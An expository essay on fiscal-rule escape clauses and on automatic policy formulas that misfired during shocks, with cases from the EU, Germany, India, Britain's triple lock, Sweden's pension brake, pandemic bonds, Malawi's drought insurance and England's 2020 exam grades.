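In *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, an IMF note from early in the pandemic, Gbohoui and Medas write that a good escape clause states which events permit a suspension, who can order it, how and when the rule returns, and who checks. They add that the government should explain all this to the public and to lenders.

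The permitting condition can be a list of events, a numerical threshold or a general description that leaves room for judgement. Lists are clear, but they omit whatever the drafters failed to imagine. Poland's clause covered war and natural disasters but not epidemics, as Davoodi and colleagues report. In 2020 Poland added epidemics and a threshold:

suspend the limit if forecast growth < average growth over the past six years − 2 percentage points

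If growth has averaged 4 per cent, a forecast below 2 per cent suspends the spending limit. The suspension requires a forecast but no declaration of emergency. The formula has the same weakness as the look-back in America's Extended Benefits programme, because a long period of slow growth lowers the average. After six years of 1 per cent growth, the limit stays in force unless forecasters expect output to shrink by more than 1 per cent.

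Usually the cabinet, parliament or both can invoke an escape clause. In Azerbaijan the president issues a decree giving reasons. Grenada, Kenya and Mongolia require parliamentary approval, while Ireland and Panama also consider the views of a fiscal council, an independent body that monitors the budget. Time limits, where they exist, are typically one or two years. Alonso and colleagues find that the average limit rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024.

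The table compares five clauses.

| Clause | What permits it | Who decides | Cap on the deviation | Time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause, as used in 2020 | A severe downturn in the EU or euro area | Commission and finance ministers | None | None | No fixed path |
| Germany | A disaster or emergency outside the state's control | A majority of all members of the Bundestag | None | One budget year, renewable | Repayment plan |
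| Switzerland | Exceptional events | A majority of all members of both chambers | None | None | Repayment over six years, extendable |
| India | Listed events or a sharp fall in growth | Central government | 0.5% of GDP | Set year by year | Government states a path to parliament |
| EU national clause for defence | Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control | Finance ministers, at the country's request | 1.5% of GDP a year | End of 2028 | Return to the agreed spending path |

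### From improvisation in 2008 to clauses in 2020

Few fiscal rules had an escape clause when the 2008 crisis began. Nearly 30 per cent of countries with national fiscal rules changed or suspended them between 2008 and 2010, according to Davoodi and colleagues. Many did so to avoid tightening their budgets in a recession, but had no plan for returning to the rules. Afterwards governments began writing escape clauses into law. The EU and Colombia added theirs in 2011, Jamaica in 2014 and Grenada in 2015. More than two thirds of fiscal rules now have an escape clause, over twice the share in 2000.

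Escape clauses were rarely active in the decade before the pandemic, with an average of 1.6 active a year in 2010–19, according to the IMF study's chart. The number rose to 52 in 2020, then fell to 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. The study's text gives 50 countries for 2020, in a count that includes temporary suspensions of the rules.

Those numbers probably overstate how many separate decisions governments made. The EU's general clause covered all 27 members. In France, Italy and Portugal, activating it also suspended the national rules automatically. The fall from 36 to 10 in 2024 is about what one would expect when the EU clause ended.

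Some governments had no usable escape clause in 2020. Indonesia suspended its deficit limit for three years, and Russia's government asked parliament to suspend a budget rule based on the oil price. Nearly 20 countries changed their limits. Brazil was more careful than most. Its government asked Congress to declare a "public calamity" with a stated end date and an estimate of the economic damage. It then put pandemic spending in a separate "war budget" and kept other spending under the ordinary limit.

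### The EU's general clause, 2020–23

The EU activated its general escape clause for the first time in March 2020. The clause requires a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, and nobody doubted that the pandemic qualified. The budget rules formally stayed in force. Countries still submitted their plans to the Commission, but they could depart from the required adjustments as long as this didn't endanger their finances in the medium term.

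The clause had no end date. In March 2021 the Commission said that its main test for ending the suspension would be whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level by the end of 2021, and the Commission had expected to bring the rules back in 2023. But in May 2022 it proposed extending the suspension for another year, citing the war in Ukraine, energy prices and disrupted supply chains. At the time it was forecasting growth of 2.7 per cent for 2022 and 2.3 per cent for 2023, which does not look like a severe downturn.

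The Commission had a reasonable case for caution. Russia was cutting gas supplies, and growth in 2023 was far weaker than forecast. But the energy crisis was a supply shock, and European inflation in 2022 was the highest since the euro began. More borrowing could protect households from high bills but could not replace the missing gas. A clause written for a collapse in demand remained active during a different kind of crisis because the Commission and finance ministers could decide that uncertainty was sufficient reason to extend it.

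The EU's general escape clause lapsed at the end of 2023. In July 2024 ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. The reform adopted that year limits a general suspension to one year at a time, so ministers have to agree to each extension.

### Germany's unused €60 billion

Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP. In a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the state's control, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can suspend the limit, but they must adopt a repayment plan at the same time. The Bundestag did this for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

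At the end of 2021 the government still had permission to borrow €60 billion that it had not needed for the pandemic. A new coalition wanted to invest in climate projects but also to obey the limit again from 2023. Early in 2022 it passed a supplementary budget for 2021 that moved the €60 billion into a climate fund. The borrowing counted toward 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the fund could spend the money years later. The government argued that the pandemic had held back investment and that public money would help the economy recover.

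A group of 197 opposition members challenged the law. On 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void for three reasons:

1. The government had not adequately explained how the borrowing responded to the pandemic. The court added that lawmakers must give fuller reasons as a crisis recedes into the past.
2. Parliament declares an emergency for a particular year, so the government can't save up the borrowing permission and use it in later years.
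3. Parliament had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

The finance ministry froze most new spending commitments within a week. The ruling also undermined a €200 billion energy relief fund, which was borrowing under permission granted in 2022. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year to cover money the government had largely spent already. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 after the finance minister refused to suspend the limit again. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP and to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit.

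The court stopped the government from turning permission to borrow in an emergency into a reserve for other purposes. But it ruled almost two years after the law, by which time ministries had built the money into their plans, and the ruling did not reduce Germany's borrowing for long. Lawmakers who wanted to spend more had to change the constitution openly, with a two-thirds majority, which they arguably should have done from the start.

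### India's half a per cent

India's deficit law set a target of 3 per cent of GDP for the central government. Its escape clause lists several grounds, including war, national calamity, a collapse in farming, structural reforms with unexpected effects on the budget, and a fall in quarterly growth to at least 3 percentage points below the average of the previous four quarters. Whatever the ground, the deficit may exceed the target by no more than half a per cent of GDP in a year.

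The government used the clause in February 2020, before the pandemic hit the Indian economy. It raised the planned deficit from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent of GDP for the fiscal year then ending and from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent for the next. Its legal ground was structural reform, mainly a corporate tax cut it had made a few months earlier. Gbohoui and Medas say that the triggering events should be outside the government's control, and a tax cut is not. The cut also reduces revenue permanently, so the government was using the clause for a lasting policy choice rather than an emergency.

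During the pandemic, India's deficit for the year to March 2021 reached 9.2 per cent of GDP. This was 6.2 points above the target, while the escape clause allowed a deviation of only 0.5 points, and the government suspended the rule altogether. In 2021 it promised to bring the deficit below 4.5 per cent by fiscal year 2025/26, and its budget for that year aimed at 4.4 per cent. India did reduce its deficit steadily, but towards a looser target, and the clause played no part in the reduction.

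### European clauses for defence and energy

Since its 2024 reform, the EU has also had a national escape clause, which lets one country depart from its agreed spending path. The Council of the EU's *Coordinated activation of the National Escape Clause* (2025) gives the legal test as "exceptional circumstances outside the control of the Member State" that have a major impact on its public finances. The country applies, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council, made up of finance ministers, decides.

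In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to apply together for the national escape clause, so they could spend more on defence in response to Russia's war and doubts about American protection. The general clause was unavailable because Europe was not in a severe downturn. Ministers approved the first 15 applications that July (Tidey, 2025). By October 2026 the number had grown to 18, including Germany, Poland and Spain (Heimberger, 2026, *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*).

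From 2025 to 2028, the clause covers the increase in defence spending since 2021, or since 2024 for some countries, up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year. If a country spent 1.3 per cent of GDP on defence in 2021 and spends 3.1 per cent in 2027, the clause covers 1.5 points of the 1.8-point increase, and the government must fit the other 0.3 into its ordinary spending path. Contracts signed by the end of 2028 still qualify if the bills arrive later.

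Even with this permission, defence spending still counts towards the 3 per cent deficit ceiling, so a country already under a deficit procedure, such as Austria, may take longer to get out of it. Countries also seem to have made only modest use of the permission so far. Heimberger cites a European Central Bank analysis that puts the increase in euro area military spending between 2024 and 2026 at about 0.3 per cent of GDP.

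In June 2026 the EU extended the clause to energy, after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. Countries can spend an extra 0.3 per cent of GDP a year on reducing their dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to a total of 0.6 per cent over 2026 to 2028. This spending counts towards the same 1.5 per cent allowance as defence.

Italy, whose debt is among the highest in Europe, had stayed out of the defence scheme. On 11 September 2026 it became the 19th country to apply, and the Commission judged that the extra spending would not endanger Italy's finances (Xinhua, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026). Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni asked for even more flexibility at the start of October. A Commission spokesperson replied that flexibility must not come at the expense of budget discipline (Cuomo, *Meloni chiede più flessibilità, Bruxelles*,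 2026). Ministers approved Italy's application on 9 November (Bonini, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*, 2026).

The Commission can still fault the budget of a country that has an escape clause. On 24 November it faulted the budgets of Finland and Germany, which both have one, and the Netherlands, which doesn't. Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole*, points out that all three had long pressed other countries to follow the rules.

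### Whether a lasting need belongs under an emergency clause

Escape clauses are designed for temporary needs. Grenada activated its clause in 2024 after Hurricane Beryl, and the extra spending can stop once the rebuilding is done. The EU's escape clause for defence expires in 2028, but the extra spending won't stop then. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035.

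The best argument for using the clause is that it is faster than rewriting the EU's rules again. Governments finished the last rewrite in early 2024 and could not have known then how quickly American policy would change. That rewrite had taken about four years, and countries near Russia wanted weapons sooner. A temporary permission also suits the one-off part of the build-up, such as refilling ammunition stores.

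The clause suits soldiers' pay and maintenance much less well, because those costs return every year. Once it ends, countries will have to raise taxes or cut other spending to fund their larger armies within the rules. Heimberger expects social protection to come under the most pressure, since it makes up around 40 per cent of government spending in the EU. A country that used the whole allowance in all four years would also add about 6 per cent of GDP to its debt. Heimberger suggests that highly indebted countries such as Portugal have made little use of the clause because they fear the tax rises or spending cuts that would follow.

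The energy extension is harder to defend. It covers subsidies for electric vehicles and the building of cycle lanes and train stations (Sorgi, 2026, *Brussels waives electric vehicle subsidies from EU spending rules*). Only measures introduced after the Iran conflict began on 28 February 2026 qualify, which nominally ties them to the shock. But European governments had known since at least 2022 that they depended too heavily on imported fuel, and train stations take years to build. Such investment may well be worth borrowing for, but a permanent allowance for it in the fiscal rule would be more honest, and governments could plan around it.

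An escape clause can reasonably cover the first few years of a lasting need while lawmakers decide how to pay for it. The EU set an end date for the extra defence spending but did not require countries to say in advance which taxes or cuts would replace the borrowing. Germany has gone further and permanently exempted most defence spending from its national rule. This avoids a sudden squeeze under that rule in 2029, but it also removes much of the pressure to choose between defence and other spending.

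### Too easy to extend, or too strict to use

Some economists complain that governments keep escape clauses open after the emergency has ended. Alonso and colleagues conclude that governments have done this, often with little accountability. The number of active clauses fell only from 52 to 36 in three years, although most economies had begun to recover by 2021. Hungary and Panama still had active clauses in 2024. Iceland first used its clause when an airline went bankrupt and later extended it through 2025 because of the pandemic.

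A long suspension doesn't prove abuse. New waves of infection were a good reason to extend clauses in 2021, and the war in Ukraine was a fresh shock for many countries. The EU case is stronger evidence of abuse, because the Commission had named a condition for ending the suspension and then continued the suspension after the economy met it.

The other complaint is that strict clauses fail when governments need them most. India's clause is the clearest example, but there are several others:

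- Panama's caps would have allowed the deficit to rise by 2 per cent of GDP in 2020, and its National Assembly passed a new law to allow more.
- Paraguay activated its clause, which permitted a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP, and then suspended its deficit rule because that was too little.
- Colombia's framework allowed extra spending of up to 20 per cent of the output gap. Even if output had fallen 8 per cent below potential, that would have provided only 1.6 per cent of GDP. The government suspended the rule for two years.
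- Peru's clause would have imposed conditions on the return to the rule, so the government suspended the rule by decree instead.

In these countries the cap did not limit borrowing in the emergency. It led governments to bypass the escape clause, which also let them avoid its other safeguards. Peru's decree avoided the conditions for returning to the fiscal rule, which were probably the most useful part of the law.

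The evidence for this second complaint comes almost entirely from one extraordinary year. A clause for rare disasters has to permit a large deviation, so controls on what the money is for and how long the suspension lasts will do more good than a tight cap on the size of the deviation. A cap of half a per cent of GDP might work for a bad harvest or a regional flood, but governments have other ways to handle small shocks, and a structural limit already allows for ordinary recessions.

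### Time limits, outside review and repayment plans

A time limit works best when it forces a new decision. Germany's Bundestag has to vote separately for each year and give its reasons, which is why the transfer of old borrowing permission was open to challenge. Without an end date, a suspension can continue because nobody acts, as has happened in the West African monetary union. But an end date doesn't guarantee that the rule will return, because ministers can extend it. If they keep to the date during a slump, they may force cuts while the economy is still weak. In 2020 Jamaica limited its suspension to one year but postponed its debt target by two, which gave the budget time to recover after the suspension ended.

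A rule can set a minimum yearly adjustment without setting an end date. Honduras requires its deficit to fall by at least 0.5 per cent of GDP a year until it reaches 1 per cent. From a deficit of 4 per cent, that could take up to six years.

At the start of the pandemic, more than half of independent fiscal councils publicly supported suspending the rules, according to Davoodi and colleagues. The councils' later warnings were more useful. Councils in several EU countries found that emergency packages included measures unrelated to the pandemic that could raise deficits for years. The Czech council warned that changes to its country's fiscal rules would outlast the crisis. Governments could ignore this advice because the councils, unlike the German court, could not cancel borrowing.

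The Commission has reviewed the defence applications leniently. It approved all 19 countries that applied by November 2026, including Italy, despite its high debt. Lenders may have been a stronger check. By mid-September only Italy and Greece had asked to use the energy extension. According to Euractiv's *Crise énergétique : les craintes du marché obligataire entravent les plans de l'UE*, analysts and officials said other governments feared a bad reaction from bond markets, with borrowing costs at their highest since the 2008 crisis. But that check is unreliable, because lenders can be relaxed for years and then panic just when a country needs to borrow.

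Repayment plans also depend on later politicians. Suppose a government borrows 3 per cent of GDP in an emergency. Repaying it over six years, the standard period in Switzerland, requires saving 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. Repaying it over 31 years requires only about 0.1 per cent a year, which is much easier to accept but leaves most of the debt in place when the next emergency arrives. Germany planned to start repaying its 2020 borrowing in 2023 and finish in 20 years. In 2022, the Bundestag moved the start to 2028 and the end to 2058. Switzerland also extended its deadline, but only to 2035. Panama's clause requires only a return to the limit within three years, not repayment of the extra debt.

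## How formulas fail in shocks they were not built for

Many automatic rules have no escape clause, so when a shock hits, officials have to either accept the formula's result or change the law in a hurry. A rule can fail because the indicator stops measuring what it was chosen to measure, voters won't accept a correct result, the trigger fires late, or the formula gives individuals the wrong result. Agencies can also fail to deliver what a rule requires, as American benefit offices did in 2020, and a rule triggered by unemployment can pay out after a fall in supply. All the cases here use fixed formulas, including the English exam calculation that newspapers called an algorithm.

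### A wage figure that stopped measuring pay rises

British law requires the state pension to rise each year at least in line with average earnings. Since 2011 governments have promised more, under a policy known as the triple lock:

annual rise = the highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5 per cent

Earnings growth compares May to July with the same months a year earlier. Inflation is the September figure.

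In the spring of 2020 millions of employees were on furlough, staying at home while the government paid most of their wages, and average earnings fell by 1 per cent. A year later most of them were back on full pay and average earnings had grown by 8.3 per cent, according to the notes to the *Social Security (Up-Rating Of Benefits) Act 2021*, though few workers had received a rise close to that.

In *Far from average*, written for the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Athow (2021) attributed the distortion to two effects. There was a base effect because growth was measured from an unusually low point. There was also a compositional effect, because low-paid people were more likely to lose their jobs, which raised average pay among those still working. When headline growth was 6.6 per cent, Athow estimated the base effect at 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points and the compositional effect at 0.4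 points, leaving underlying growth of 3.2 to 4.4 per cent.

The table shows what different formulas give for the two years, in per cent. The last row applies a formula the government plans to use from 2030, assuming it protects the pension's value relative to earnings before the pandemic.

| | 2020 review | 2021 review | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings growth | −1.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
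| Price inflation | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Triple lock | 2.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Rise actually paid | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Formula planned for 2030 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Parliament had to pass a law in both 2020 and 2021. In 2020 earnings had fallen, so the legal link to earnings would have frozen the pension. An Act allowed ministers to pay the promised 2.5 per cent instead. The following year, the pensions secretary's statement to the House of Commons, *Pensions Update* (Coffey, 2021), called the earnings figure a "statistical anomaly" and proposed setting the link aside for one year. Following the formula would have cost about £4–5 billion more in the first year, according to the pensions department's release *Legislation to ensure fairness for pensioners and taxpayers* (2021). It would also have raised the starting point for every later increase.

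Ministers could have corrected the earnings figure instead of dropping it. Opperman (2021), in *State Retirement Pensions*, rejected this because statisticians had no single accepted way to estimate underlying growth. But the Pensions Policy Institute's *Basing the State Pension rise on average earnings over two years* (2021) suggested using earnings growth over two years, which needs no such estimate. Earnings had risen by 7.2 per cent in that time and the pension had already gone up by 2.5 per cent, so a rise of 4.6 per cent would have kept the two level. An amended version of the *Social Security (Up-rating of Benefits) Bill* would have kept the earnings link and adjusted the figure for the pandemic, but the final Act used prices. This had its own weakness, because the increase was based on September's inflation of 3.1 per cent, and by the time pensioners received it in April 2022, prices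 were rising by 9 per cent a year.

The triple lock is still in force, and pensions will rise by 3.9 per cent in April 2027, in line with earnings (McFadden, 2026, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*). In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that from April 2030 the pension will instead rise by the higher of inflation and 2.5 per cent, plus any extra needed to maintain its value relative to earnings (Self, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). Bell (2026), in *The Future of the Triple Lock*, justifies the change on grounds of long-run cost. Under the present formula, the pension rises faster than wages in bad years and keeps that gain permanently. Bell estimates that the change will save £15 billion a year by 2040. The new formula would also have avoided most of the distortion in 2021, because it compares the levels of the pension and earnings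 rather than one year's growth.

### The American fall that never came

Social Security, the American state pension, also depends on average pay. The national wage index for the year a worker turns 60 helps set that worker's pension for life, so one bad year for wages can permanently lower the pensions of people who turn 60 that year.

In July 2020 the programme's chief actuary told Congress that the index might fall by 5.9 per cent that year instead of rising by 3.5 per cent. That would have left people born in 1960 with pensions 9.1 per cent lower than expected, or $189 a month less for an average earner, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Members of Congress proposed fixes. By January 2021 the Congressional Budget Office expected a fall of only 0.5 per cent, NBC Connecticut reported. The index ultimately rose, according to PERC's *Good news for workers born in 1960*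 (2021).

The compositional effect probably explains much of the surprise. According to the Center for Retirement Research, the index is total wages divided by the number of people who earned any. Suppose five people earn 80 and five earn 20, so the average is 50. If one of the low earners earns nothing all year, the average for the other nine rises to 53.3, although nobody got a pay rise. The same distortion that made Britain's figure too high may therefore have protected Americans born in 1960.

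Congress lost nothing by waiting, but it could also have safely passed a provision that the index may never drop below the previous year's level. Such a provision costs nothing if the index rises, and it would have been worth having anyway because the index had already fallen slightly in 2009.

### Swedish pensions after 2008

Sweden's public pensions normally follow average incomes. Today's workers pay for them through contributions, with help from reserves called buffer funds. If the system owes more than it has, the formula automatically reduces the yearly increase, and it restores pensions when the finances recover, according to Settergren, the researcher responsible for developing the mechanism. The size of the reduction depends on the balance ratio:

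balance ratio = (value of contributions + buffer funds) ÷ pensions owed

The value of contributions is one year's payments multiplied by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out.

Share prices collapsed in 2008, and the buffer funds lost about a fifth of their value. The balance ratio for 2010 would have been 0.967, requiring a reduction of 3.3 per cent. Parliament changed the mechanism in 2009, before it had ever been used and with an election due in September 2010. It replaced the funds' latest value with a three-year average, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and roughly halved the reduction.

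The averaging only helped once. At the end of 2009 contributions were worth 6,362 billion kronor, the buffer funds held 827 billion and the system owed 7,512 billion, a deficit of 323 billion. The funds' three-year average was 811 billion, less than their current value, because it still included 2008. So the ratio for 2011 was:

(6,362 + 811) ÷ 7,512 = 0.955

The exact figure was 0.9549, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009*. Without averaging it would have been 0.957. To get the change in pensions, officials multiplied the ratio by the growth of average incomes and divided by 1.016, because Swedish pensions start out higher in exchange for growing 1.6 per cent a year more slowly:

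1.0186 × 0.9549 ÷ 1.016 = 0.957

A monthly pension of 10,000 kronor fell to about 9,570. Pensions had already dropped by 3 per cent in 2010. The government softened the effect with income tax cuts for pensioners.

Unlike the triple lock in 2021, Sweden's pension formula measured what it was meant to measure. Pensioners lost income because the system really was short of money. The cuts came in 2010 and 2011, when the economy was already recovering, which probably made them less harmful than cuts during the recession would have been. Swedish lawmakers made one early adjustment and then let two years of cuts go ahead, whereas Congress overrode its formula for doctors' fees 17 times.

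### Pandemic bonds that paid in the fourth month

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to raise money for poor countries hit by an epidemic. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. These included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, a wait of about 12 weeks and exponential growth of cases in the poorer countries.

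China reported the coronavirus outbreak on 31 December 2019. At the end of 9 April 2020, the World Bank still considered the last condition for its pandemic bonds to pay out unmet (Insurance Insider ILS, *World Bank confirms pandemic bond remains untriggered by Covid-19 pandemic*). On 17 April, the firm that did the calculation ruled that the outbreak was growing fast enough in poor countries (Euromoney, *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*). The Bank dated the trigger to 31 March, so confirming it took more than two weeks (Central Banking, *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*).

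On 27 April the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and it had transferred all the money by 30 September, according to the World Bank (2020). The Bank's board, using ordinary discretion, had already approved about $1.9 billion of emergency projects on 2 April.

The payout was small partly because the contract capped losses on the safer bonds and related swaps, worth $275 million, at 16.67 per cent in a coronavirus outbreak, which came to $45.84 million. The riskier ones lost all $150 million, according to Artemis, a trade publication.

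Investors need conditions that nobody can manipulate, and a strict trigger avoids paying for outbreaks that soon die out. But health ministries can do most with money before cases multiply, so exponential growth is a poor condition for releasing it. Reported cases were also a weak indicator, because countries that do few tests find few cases. This makes the trigger slowest where health systems are weakest. When the bonds triggered, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 per cent of the global total.

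### Drought insurance for the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, sells governments what insurers call parametric cover, which is insurance that pays according to a formula. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how badly crops have suffered and how many people need help. If the estimate passes a threshold, the insurer pays without inspecting any fields.

Malawi paid a $5 million premium for drought insurance for the 2015/16 season. The rains failed, the government declared an emergency in April 2016 and 6.7 million people were short of food, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. Under the insurance formula, no payment was due. African Risk Capacity investigated and found that the modellers had assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, and the rain had failed at the worst time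 for that crop.

With the crop corrected, the same rainfall triggered a payment of about $8 million, which reached Malawi only in early 2017. The agency concluded that its software was sound and only the input was wrong, but ActionAid blamed defects in the model, the data and the process. Either way, Malawi received the money only because people reopened a calculation that was supposed to be automatic.

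Later payouts to Malawi went better. After the country's driest season since 1981, the insurance paid out at least $14.2 million, partly because different regions had separate policies, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. In August 2024 the government received $11.2 million for a drought linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific (AllAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million*). The formula triggered this payout without a dispute, but the money still came months after the president declared a disaster in March, because this insurance pays at the end of the season, as Capacity4dev notes.

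### Exam grades that were right only on average

England cancelled its school exams in the summer of 2020. Teachers supplied a grade for each student and ranked everyone taking the subject. The education secretary had told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years as far as possible, according to the Economics Observatory. Since teachers tend to be generous, Ofqual set most of their grades aside and kept the rankings. For each grade in each subject, it calculated how many students at a school should receive it:

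share of students = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The term q is the share of this year's students expected to get it, based on their earlier exams, p is the same prediction for the school's past students, and r is the share of this year's students with earlier results on record.

In a class of 25 where everyone has earlier results, r is 1. If 4 per cent of past students got the top grade, and the predicted shares are 12 per cent for this year and 8 per cent for past years, the formula gives 4 + (12 − 8), or 8 per cent. The two highest-ranked students get the top grade, and a third who deserves it does not. At a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade and the intake had not changed, even a brilliant student could not get it.

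Ofqual also ignored whether a school was improving, because it had found that three-year trends were too unstable to predict the next year. Very small classes had too little history for the formula, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for them, as set out in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). That helped private schools, which have more small classes.

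On 13 August students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The national distribution of grades was close to that of earlier years, as ministers had asked, but about 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After four days of protests, the government gave students their teachers' grades instead. The share of top grades (A or A*) rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths. Using teachers' grades was kinder to individual students but did not keep results in line with earlier years, which was the one thing the formula had done well.

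A pension formula that is slightly wrong can be corrected the following year. But when an error deprives a student of a university place or leads a benefits agency to wrongly pursue someone for a debt, errors in other people's favour do not make up for the harm to that person.

### Germany's emergency brake

The German parliament wrote its rule during the Covid-19 pandemic. Regional leaders had agreed with Chancellor Angela Merkel to shut down when infections rose, but many did not, according to AFP's *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021). On 21 April 2021 the Bundestag made the restrictions automatic, so regional leaders no longer had a choice. Once a district's seven-day total of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, restrictions began two days later, according to the German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake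 passed* (2021). They included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and ended after five working days below 100. The rule expired at the end of June.

People stayed at home more. In the brake's first week, night-time movement fell by 12 percentage points more in districts under curfew than in others, compared with 2019, according to Destatis' *Night-time mobility going down 12 percentage points more with curfew imposed* (2021). The evidence on infections is much weaker. National cases peaked within days of the start, too soon for the curfew to have caused the decline. According to *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, vaccination, the season, changes in testing and people anticipating the rules all affected the numbers at once. The brake clearly solved the problem of leaders who would not act, but it is uncertain whether it prevented many infections.

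In a survey by the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, 60 per cent of respondents considered the curfew inappropriate, although 57 per cent of those aged 60 and over supported it (BfR, *Nighttime curfew met with mixed acceptance*).

The indicator counted recorded infections, which rise when a city tests more people. Tübingen ran a mass-testing project that spring, and by 24 April its rate was 199, against 188 for the surrounding state. The *Tübingen model study* reports that the city's rate would never have passed the state's without the cases that only the project may have found, though the city's infections were still growing faster. Vaccination also changed what the threshold meant, because 100 infections led to far fewer hospital admissions once most old people were protected. In September 2021 Germany made hospital admissions its main indicator.

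### When people respond to the rule

A mayor who wanted to keep shops open under the German rule had a reason to test fewer people. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote more generally in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. In the case he was writing about, central bankers had noticed that bank deposits and spending moved together, so they tried to restrain spending by limiting deposits. Banks and their customers then had a reason to do business in ways that didn't show up in the deposit figures, and the figures stopped tracking spending.

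Indicators can mislead even when nobody is manipulating them, so Goodhart's law does not explain every case. Furlough affected the formula for pensions, and a change in the maize Malawi's farmers grew affected an insurance formula, but neither change was made for that purpose. Officials can correct a temporary distortion and return to the same indicator, whereas manipulation will continue until the rule changes. Rainfall is a good indicator in this respect because no government can alter it.

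Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate how people behave from past data, but that behaviour depends partly on the policy people expect. If the policy changes, the estimates may no longer hold. Kydland and Prescott's equation for unemployment shows how. With the natural rate at 5 per cent, λ at 1 and expected inflation at 2 per cent, it becomes:

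unemployment = 7 − inflation

If inflation has varied unpredictably around 2 per cent, past data will show that unemployment equals 7 − inflation, and an official might conclude that a rule of 4 per cent inflation will reduce unemployment to 3 per cent. The rule works only until people expect 4 per cent inflation. The equation then becomes 9 − inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The old estimate was no use for choosing the new policy because it was accurate only while people expected inflation of about 2 per cent.

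The same doubt applies to payments triggered by a recession. Economists measure how much households spend from one-off cheques, many of them unexpected. Under a permanent rule, families would know that a recession brings money. They might save less beforehand and keep spending when unemployment rises, which would help steady the economy, or they might raise their spending less when the payment arrives. Economists cannot tell from surprise payments which effect would be larger.

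### Which failures could have been found beforehand

Testing the formulas on unusual inputs would have exposed several of these faults, even if no one had predicted a pandemic. For example, if earnings fall by 5 per cent and then return to their old level, the triple lock raises the pension by 2.5 per cent and then by 5.3 per cent. The pension ends up 7.9 per cent higher, while earnings are no higher than before. During the 2020 lockdown, the Resolution Foundation's *Locked in* forecast a similar pattern, with pensions rising by 7.6 per cent over two years and earnings by 1.5 per cent. It got the size of the increases wrong but identified the fault more than a year before the government acted.

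Malawi's problem could also have been found beforehand. After the dispute, the disaster-risk fund GFDRR (2017) set out a method for varying the model's inputs to see how much the results change. Such a test would have shown whether the length of the growing season mattered, and asking farmers what they had planted would have supplied the right value. The pandemic bonds had a real precedent in the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018, which killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payout because too few people died in a second country.

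Ofqual found the problem in time but published the A-level grades anyway. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* reports that, before the results came out, Ofqual considered analyses that looked for "extremely able students" at schools with more average intakes. Swedish officials could also calculate the coming pension cut, but not how large a cut voters would tolerate. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *The Orange Report* warned that the slump would reach pensioners in 2010.

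No test could have revealed some other failures in advance. Before 2020 nobody could have known that governments would pay millions of people to stay at home, or which workers would lose their jobs. The previous recession was little guide, since changes in the workforce had moved British earnings growth by at most 0.7 points in 2008–09, according to the ONS (2022). The American forecast was wrong in the other direction, predicting damage that never came. The failures that Goodhart and Lucas described are the hardest to find in advance, because the data that would reveal them do not exist until the rule is in force and people respond to it.

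## Interest-rate formulas, trading halts and emergency lending

A central bank can take weeks to decide on an interest rate, so it can treat a formula as advice. A stock exchange has only minutes to act when prices collapse, so it uses a formula to halt trading automatically. Emergency lending still depends on officials, but some economists want to automate it because AI could make financial panics much faster. The interest-rate rules and trading halts described here are fixed formulas, while the theory about faster panics is about investors who use AI.

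### The Taylor rule

The best-known formula for interest rates comes from John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, applied it to the Federal Reserve's main rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the interest rate, p is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, which is negative when output is below potential. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The last 2 is the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

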